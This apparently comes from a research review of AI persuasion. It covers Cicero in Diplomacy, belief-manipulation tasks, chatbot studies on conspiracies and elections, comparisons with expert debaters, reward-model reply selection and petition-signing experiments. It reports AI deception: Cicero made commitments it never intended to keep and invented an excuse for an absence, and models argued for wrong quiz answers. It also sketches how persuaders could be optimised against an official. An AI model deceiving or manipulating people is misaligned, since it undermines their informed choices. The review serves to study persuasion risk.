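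Modelling the target might still help a persuader who can manage without doing so. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, trained small language models to argue for the prosecution in cases from London's historical criminal court. Some models practised only on simulated judges who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence. Others also practised on judges with various biases. A conservative judge, for instance, changes her belief less than the evidence justifies. If she starts at 50% confidence in guilt, the evidence justifies 80%, and she gives her old belief a weight of 0.4, she ends at 68% (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80).

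Models that practised on varied judges changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only on Bayesian judges, even when the judge was GPT-5-mini, a different model. All of the judges were simulated, so the experiment does not show that such practice would help with real ones.

### Changing beliefs by acting

A persuader can also change what people believe by controlling what they see. An AI assistant that manages the planner's files could put the engineers' report at the top of her pile, or leave her off the email that corrects it.

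*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give characters specified beliefs by moving characters and objects between rooms in a simulated building. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks required up to three such outcomes at once, or required a character to hold a belief about another character's belief.

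The researchers gave six models 600 tasks, of which 440 involved a false belief. They also wrote a story version of each task and asked the models what the characters believed. These are the results for the four strongest models on the false-belief tasks, with human results for comparison:

| | Answered every question correctly | Produced every belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
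| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| People | Not tested | 54.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the questions but was the weakest of the four models at producing beliefs. GPT-5 had the lowest score on the questions, yet it was far ahead when it had to act and succeeded at 74 tasks whose story versions it failed. This is direct evidence that question-and-answer scores can be a poor guide to planning theory of mind.

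The human score comes from 40 online participants who had passed two practice tasks. They used a drag-and-drop display while the models worked in text, so the comparison is rough. The test is also narrow, because its characters go wherever the model sends them, believe only what they have seen and never question why they were asked to leave the room. A real planner might refuse to leave, or call a colleague to find out what she missed.

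All the models and the human participants did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues regard this as a good sign for safety, though they note the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. This finding offers limited reassurance in any case, because MindGames shows that a persuader can steer someone using only true statements.

### Cicero

The best-known earlier attempt to combine predictions about people with negotiation was Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Each turn, the game's seven players negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously. Promises are not binding, but a player who cannot win allies will struggle.

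Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describe how Cicero linked its predictions to its messages:

1. A model trained on human games predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planning program adjusted these predictions for what each player stood to gain, and chose Cicero's own best move.
3. From the moves that the other player was fairly likely to make, Cicero picked the one that would help it most.
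4. A language model wrote a message that fitted both players' planned moves.
5. Filters removed nonsense, contradictions and messages that were likely to leave Cicero worse off.

Cicero repeated the planning every time it sent or received a message. The adjustment in the second step kept it from simply assuming that players would keep their promises. In simplified form, it made the probability of a move proportional to τ × e^(Q/λ), where τ is the probability from the model of human play and Q is the move's value to the player. A higher λ keeps the prediction closer to that model. Suppose the model gives France an 80% chance of keeping a promise and a 20% chance of breaking it, and breaking it is worth one unit more to France. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, so the chance of betrayal rises to about 40%, compared with about 22% when λ = 10.

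Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. No in-game messages suggested that anyone had recognised it as a machine.

These results show that Cicero was good at Diplomacy, but not that it was persuasive. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured persuasion separately by recording players' intended moves before each round of negotiation. It counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player then made a suggested move they had not planned. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, but it persuaded people in only 10.9% of attempts, while people persuaded one another in 21.1%. In separate games between copies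 of Cicero, playing France instead of a middling country helped 14 times as much as the best form of communication.

Cicero shared a weakness with o3. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, how it represented plans limited its ability to ask questions or reveal information strategically, and it did not consider how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, have since built software that lets general language models play the full game without extra training or a specialised design like Cicero's. They found that larger models played best.

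Meta's team described Cicero as largely honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) found cases in which it made commitments it never intended to keep. After a ten-minute outage, it explained its absence with a story about a girlfriend. In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet an automatic check, which was often wrong, found that Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to one another. The players knew that a machine was playing and became good at spotting it, so distrust may explain some of Cicero's failure to persuade them.

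## How far AI moves opinions, compared with human persuaders

In MindGames, o3 persuaded people at least as often as untrained human persuaders, but the players were choosing between invented proposals. Other experiments measure how far a conversation with a chatbot moves opinions that people already hold. The most recent ones also compare chatbots with people who argue or raise money for a living.

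### A typical conversation experiment

Many of these studies resemble one on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It had four steps:

1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, and their evidence for it, in their own words.
2. GPT-4 Turbo turned the description into a short statement, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
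3. The treated group exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had their reasons in front of it and instructions to change their minds. The control group talked to it about something unrelated.
4. Everyone rated the statement again.

The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The reduction is usually summarized as about 20% of the starting level, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64, less sure of the theory but still inclined to believe it. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Two months later, participants' ratings had not changed significantly since the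 conversations.

These detailed figures predate a correction. *Science*, which published the study, issued a warning about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The effect was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

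Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The conversations raised belief substantially as well as lowering it, and participants trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments.

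Lin, Czarnek and colleagues used a similar design for elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Americans rated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that supported one of them. According to Polskie Radio, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

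The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. Rand said in an AFP report that about one in ten respondents changed the vote they said they would cast (*Studies*, 2025). The effect on a real campaign is unclear because these were survey answers and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Early comparisons with people

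Chatbots can change people's opinions, but studies comparing them directly with human persuaders show no detectable difference on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven of these studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 SD in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

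Chance would account for only about a quarter of the variation among the results behind that average, which suggests that AI did better in some settings and people in others. Hölbling and colleagues could not tell which features of a study mattered, because they had only 12 results and none of the features they tested was significant on its own. The studies also used models that are now old.

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans single messages written by GPT-4 or by political consultants. GPT-4's ordinary messages were on average 2 to 3 points more persuasive than the consultants', but the advantage was clear only for positions associated with the American right, such as the claim that elections are rigged.

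### Chatbots and campaign videos

Two studies from largely the same team reached opposite conclusions about whether chatbots persuade better than campaign videos. In the first, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that American state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy because of students he had taught. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three different issues.

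The later study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested four newer models on 12,988 people. On the same tuition policy, the models raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a short video raised it by 13.5. The models also had a larger effect on support for the minimum wage policy, 13.6 points compared with 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the video's effect from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. They then tested even newer models without a human comparison.

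Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to better models, which is plausible, but the chatbots also wrote much more and had different instructions. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, compared with 258 and 281 in the two earlier experiments. In 2025 the researchers had told the model to listen, build rapport and show compassion, whereas the later instructions either just asked it to persuade or told it to rely on information. The two studies therefore cannot separate the effect of a better model from that of a longer or differently written argument. They also don't compare equal amounts of attention, since most people take longer to read 614 words than to watch a one-minute advertisement.

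Campaigns also have to get people to start a conversation, which survey researchers do by paying them. The 2025 study estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The team still judged traditional methods much easier to scale.

### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz questions have correct answers, so the study could measure whether a persuader left someone worse informed, which is harder to show with political opinions. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another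 participant, who had secret instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed advice towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
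| Accuracy after truthful advice | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy after deceptive advice | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so nearly 30% of the answers in the second row would have been wrong even without a persuader. Claude's deception therefore added about 15 wrong answers per hundred questions, and human deception added about 8.

The quiz is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest, because following bad advice cost the quiz takers money. Claude was better than the human persuaders at getting people to follow bad advice. However, the sums were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary online participants, whereas the prediction was about trained people.

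Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the tenth question. The decline was clear only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed highly confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders saw no such drop. People apparently learned to distrust the chatbot once they had caught it arguing for a wrong answer, which would be a serious problem for any system that has to deceive the same official repeatedly.

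A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. DeepSeek was significantly better than the humans at promoting wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2% on the question types both experiments used), but its leads on right answers and overall were not statistically significant.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Most of these comparisons tested AI against amateurs or ready-made human messages. The strongest test so far against skilled people in live conversation is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion.

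In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI or human persuader, without being told which, or with a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. A typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

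Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to give people a fair chance:

| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, with £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, same prizes | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
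| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, same prizes | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Persuaders earned more per conversation the better they did relative to the AI. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, picking those they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

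The AI moved opinions by about 13 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. That lead is large relative to the debaters' effect but small relative to the whole scale. Still, among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI's lead was also larger among people who initially disagreed more, though people who already agree have less room to move.

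The researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two studies, which could reveal a few exceptional individuals hidden by the averages. The best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Nobody held enough conversations for a precise score, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards their group's average. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a nominally statistically significant margin, fewer than the about 16 that chance would produce if people and the AI were equally persuasive.

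During the coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only one point, which could be chance. When the debaters in each study are compared with the AI conversations in the same study, the AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

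### Speed, length and claim density

The AI had an advantage over the human debaters because it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before replying and write messages about as long as a debater's.

This AI did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the fast or slow version, this is good evidence that speed and length together caused the AI's lead, but it does not show which mattered more. A tight word limit may also change how a model argues in other ways, and participants found the restricted AI less informative, less understanding and less enjoyable to talk to.

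Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive mainly because it could fit in more information. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for claim density, AI no longer had a detectable advantage over people.

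This is weaker evidence about causes than the speed test. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims, and those who made more also differed in how fast and how much they wrote. Being persuadable may also lead to more claims, because an interested listener may ask questions that draw them out. And thirteen group averages can show a strong correlation even if the number of claims explains little about which individual conversations succeed.

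The study's figures also suggest that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, coaching raised the debaters' average from about 3.0 claims per conversation (1.6 ÷ 0.54) to about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and had longer conversations, yet it was only about as persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or they may have been helped by arguments that a fact-checker would not count.

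Other studies suggest different explanations, though these also rest on correlations. Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Urging people to take some concrete action was strongly associated with how far they moved, while using sources and numbers was barely associated with it. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success in the quiz to words of total conviction, such as "completely". In the debaters' study, however, AI used fewer such words than people did.

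If the number of claims does matter, each additional claim should have less effect. An increase from 12 claims to 37, roughly triple, was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. If the pattern is logarithmic, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, more than most people would read in one sitting.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate ones were hardly more likely to say their partner had lied. In the quiz, by contrast, people became more sceptical after Claude argued for answers they were confident were wrong. People can only penalise a falsehood if they recognise it. The planner would probably notice a false claim about her own zoning rules, but might miss one about the power consumption of computer chips.

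### Raising money

The fourth study measured donations, because people can change a rating on a slider without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude's effect was about three times as large, although the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude also persuaded more people to donate, by 6 percentage points, but a larger part of its advantage came from donors giving more of their bonus.

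So the AI's advantage extended beyond survey answers. However, the sum was tiny, and participants had only just received the money.

### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations in the first three studies. For the 2,782 people who answered, these were the effects at each point:

| | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later |
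|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

The AI's remaining effect was small but statistically detectable, while the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. Unlike the original experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

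Other studies found slower decay over shorter periods. In the 2025 study of campaign videos, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks (0.206 ÷ 0.363), and the conspiracy study found almost no decline in two months. The shorter follow-ups probably explain part of the difference. The subject may also matter. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence for a conspiracy is false may have less reason to believe it again, whereas news and other people's arguments keep changing opinions on public policy in different directions.

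How much this matters to a persuader depends on when the decision is made. If the planner can approve the data centre at the end of the conversation, the immediate effect matters most, and her change of heart the next spring may come too late to undo the approval. If the application goes to a committee in six months, the persuader would probably have to argue the case again. These experiments cannot show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether she would tire of them.

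### Who took part

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants earned about £12 an hour, partly for reading the persuader's messages. Outside a study, many people would stop reading a stranger's 294-word message about policy after the first few lines, and a busy official might never open it. The AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but all 49 consisted of these paid volunteers.

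So far there is little sign that people resist persuasion more when they know they are dealing with an AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was just as persuasive about tuition fees when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human. Neither test involved an official with reason to suspect that someone was using the AI to get something from them.

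The human persuaders were restricted too. They could only write, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start typing until the other person had replied. Canvassers normally work in person, where tone of voice and a quick reaction to someone's expression may help them. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might have done better than the people in the study. Face-to-face conversation would also remove much of the AI's advantage in speed, unless the AI could speak.

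Everyone in the study was also talking to a stranger. Decision-makers take much of their advice from people they have known for years, whose past advice they can judge and who will still be there if a decision goes wrong. The planner's deputy may need only one sentence to persuade her that the site no longer floods. The debaters and canvassers had no such history with their listeners, so an AI that persuades people better than they do has not been shown to persuade the planner better than her deputy could.

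## What makes AI more or less persuasive

Some AI systems are much more persuasive than others, which the averages in the last section don't show. A chatbot's operator chooses the model, can train it further, writes its instructions and decides what to tell it about the listener. The listener may also have heard something about the chatbot. Researchers have varied each of these factors to see which ones affect how persuasive the chatbot is.

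### Size, training and instructions

The largest experiments appeared in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Across three studies, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. As in the debaters' study, participants rated a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged about nine minutes.

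The main difficulty was to separate causes that usually go together. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text and then adjust its behaviour in a second stage, called post-training. A newer model often differs from its predecessor in both. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took open models of many sizes and gave them all the same post-training for ordinary conversation. They also assigned instructions, extra training for persuasion and personal information about the listener at random. These were the gains:

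| Change | Gain in persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Open models trained to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
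| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than many people had feared. On these estimates, a model trained with 100 times as much computation would be 3.2 points more persuasive, which is less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, moved them by 10.5. A forecast based on size alone could therefore miss most of the change in persuasiveness between product updates.

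The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This fits the link between claim density and persuasion in the debaters' study. Human campaigners use moral reframing, which ties a policy to listeners' values, and deep canvassing, which draws out their views before arguing, but both did worse than the plain instruction. Models may carry out these techniques badly, or people may find them less convincing from a machine.

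### How a reward model picks a reply

A reward model is a second AI system that scores what the first one writes. Hackenburg and colleagues built and used theirs in four steps:

1. They took 56,283 conversations after which they had measured the participant's opinion.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that outcome from the conversation up to any given point.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third study.
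4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Suppose the planner tells such a system that the site floods, and the system drafts three replies. One cites a drainage survey, another returns to the subject of jobs, and the third is a question about which part of the site she means. The reward model gives the highest score to the draft that looks most like replies that came before large changes of opinion, and it does not need an explanation of why those replies worked.

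The gain from picking the top-scoring draft depends on how much the drafts differ and how well the scores track their real effects. The best of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of one point and correlate with the scores at 0.3, picking the top draft gains about half a point (1.63 × 0.3). Using 20 drafts increases the gain only slightly, while halving the variation between drafts halves it. Post-training tends to make commercial systems' replies more uniform, which may be why reward models helped them so little. The method was enough to make a small open model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so people with modest computers could build a strong persuader.

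Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not detectably make them more persuasive. Some of those conversations probably succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade, so the same words would work less well on other listeners.

The reward model uses aggregate prediction for a task that one might expect to require theory of mind. It needs tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes, far more than heads of planning could supply, so a persuader would have to train it on conversations with the general public and hope that officials react similarly.

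### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were about 13 points less likely to be accurate than those of the older GPT-4o. Reward models lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points.

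The false claims may not have been what made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large open model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models asked for more and more information may run out of reliable facts and fall back on less reliable claims.

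The team also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined the best model, instructions, training and personal information. The 500 conversations that a statistical model picked as likely to be the most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.1 points. In these conversations 30% of the claims were inaccurate, about twice the usual share. A campaign that talks to each voter once might accept that error rate, but it works badly for a lobbyist who has to meet the planner again after her engineers have checked his figures.

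### Does it help to know the listener?

If persuasion depended on an accurate model of the individual, telling an AI about its listener should make it much more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show this. In the study, 900 Americans held short, timed debates with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people without them. When GPT-4 did not have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters did not benefit from the facts.

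Testing whether the facts helped GPT-4 requires comparing its results with and without them. The article originally reported a significant difference, but in an *Author Correction* (2026) the team traced this to a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the facts (1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49), but the confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the experiment does not establish whether personalisation had any effect.

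Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported clearer benefits from personalising messages, based on seven small studies with a total of 1,788 participants. In one, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. The more extraverted a participant was, the more they favoured the first. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. It worked about as well when participants knew that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities. However, these participants were judging which advertisement was more effective, and a person can recognise that a message was written for someone like her without changing her mind.

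Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured readers' opinions directly. GPT-4 wrote 200-word political messages for 8,587 Americans, using up to nine facts about each reader. Messages based on correct facts moved opinions by 4.8 points, messages based on deliberately wrong facts by 3.1, and generic messages by 6.2. The correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from the wrongly tailored or generic ones, and using nine facts worked no better than using one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one.

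Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones on two of their four issues. They suggest that GPT-4 may have had a wrong or stereotyped idea of what, say, older Democrats believe. In principle, personal information should never make a persuader less effective, because, as *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out, the persuader can always fall back on the generic message.

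The *Science* study gives the most precise estimate, a gain of 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 53,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, though adjusting for people's starting opinions reduces the number. A study with a few hundred people will usually miss the effect, and any statistically significant result will greatly exaggerate its size.

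The kind of information used to personalise messages may matter too. Teeny and Matz argued that demographic facts are too crude and that psychological traits would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that demographic facts are what campaigns actually have and do shape political opinions. The *Science* study partly tests this disagreement, because its models also received participants' starting opinions and their written reasons for them. No version of personalisation increased persuasion by more than one point.

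Information about the individual can still matter. The experiments measure what a file adds to a conversation, and people apparently reveal much of what is useful as they talk. A chatbot without a file on the planner can still respond when she says that the site floods. In the *Science* study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model, though it also gave the model room to say more. The files also didn't contain what the planner's deputy knows, such as which report the planner has never read. In MindGames, access to facts of that kind made o3 far more successful against the program.

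Personalisation might also make AI more persuasive over time by building trust. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, one had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the person. With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, but these increases were about the same in all three groups. The researchers attribute them to repeated exposure, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the changing daily topics or growing familiarity with the questions may explain some of the increases.

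At first, participants were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the plain one, by 0.35 and 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it unsettling when a stranger seems to know a lot about them. However, on the first day the version with a memory had nothing to remember and differed from the plain version only in its instructions to personalise, so its manner may have put people off. Willingness rose in every group, and participants with the questionnaire version largely caught up with those using the plain one. Participants also told the version with a memory slightly more about themselves as the days passed, which would be useful to a patient persuader. The study measured closeness and attitudes to advice, so it cannot show whether any of this makes people easier to persuade.

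### From opinions to actions

Almost all of these experiments measured what people said they thought. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model promoting a petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or pig welfare, while a control group discussed something neutral. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate site and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

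In the first study, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points and the average donation to the organisation by 8 pence, out of bonuses that ranged from £0.50 to £4. In the second study, which used newer models and different instructions, it raised the share who signed by 19.7 points. These are large effects, though signing a petition takes little effort and participants were paid for their attention.

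The more surprising result came from comparing versions of the persuader. If opinions drive actions, the versions that changed opinions most should also have produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight strategies in the second it was 0.18. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at raising support for a petition, as in the *Science* study, but the worst at getting people to sign it:

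| Strategy in the second study | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| All techniques combined | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

The correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any link harder to detect. Because the correlations compare strategies rather than people, they do not rule out that people whose opinions change are more likely to act. The poor result for information is more convincing because it reversed the ranking expected from opinion studies.

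A likely explanation is that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from supporters who needed prompting to sign. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation.

Opinion studies are therefore good evidence that AI can influence people, but weak evidence about which methods would get them to act. The findings about information, reward models and personalisation may not hold for actions. The comparison with professional canvassers is better evidence about actions, since Claude's advantage was in actual donations.

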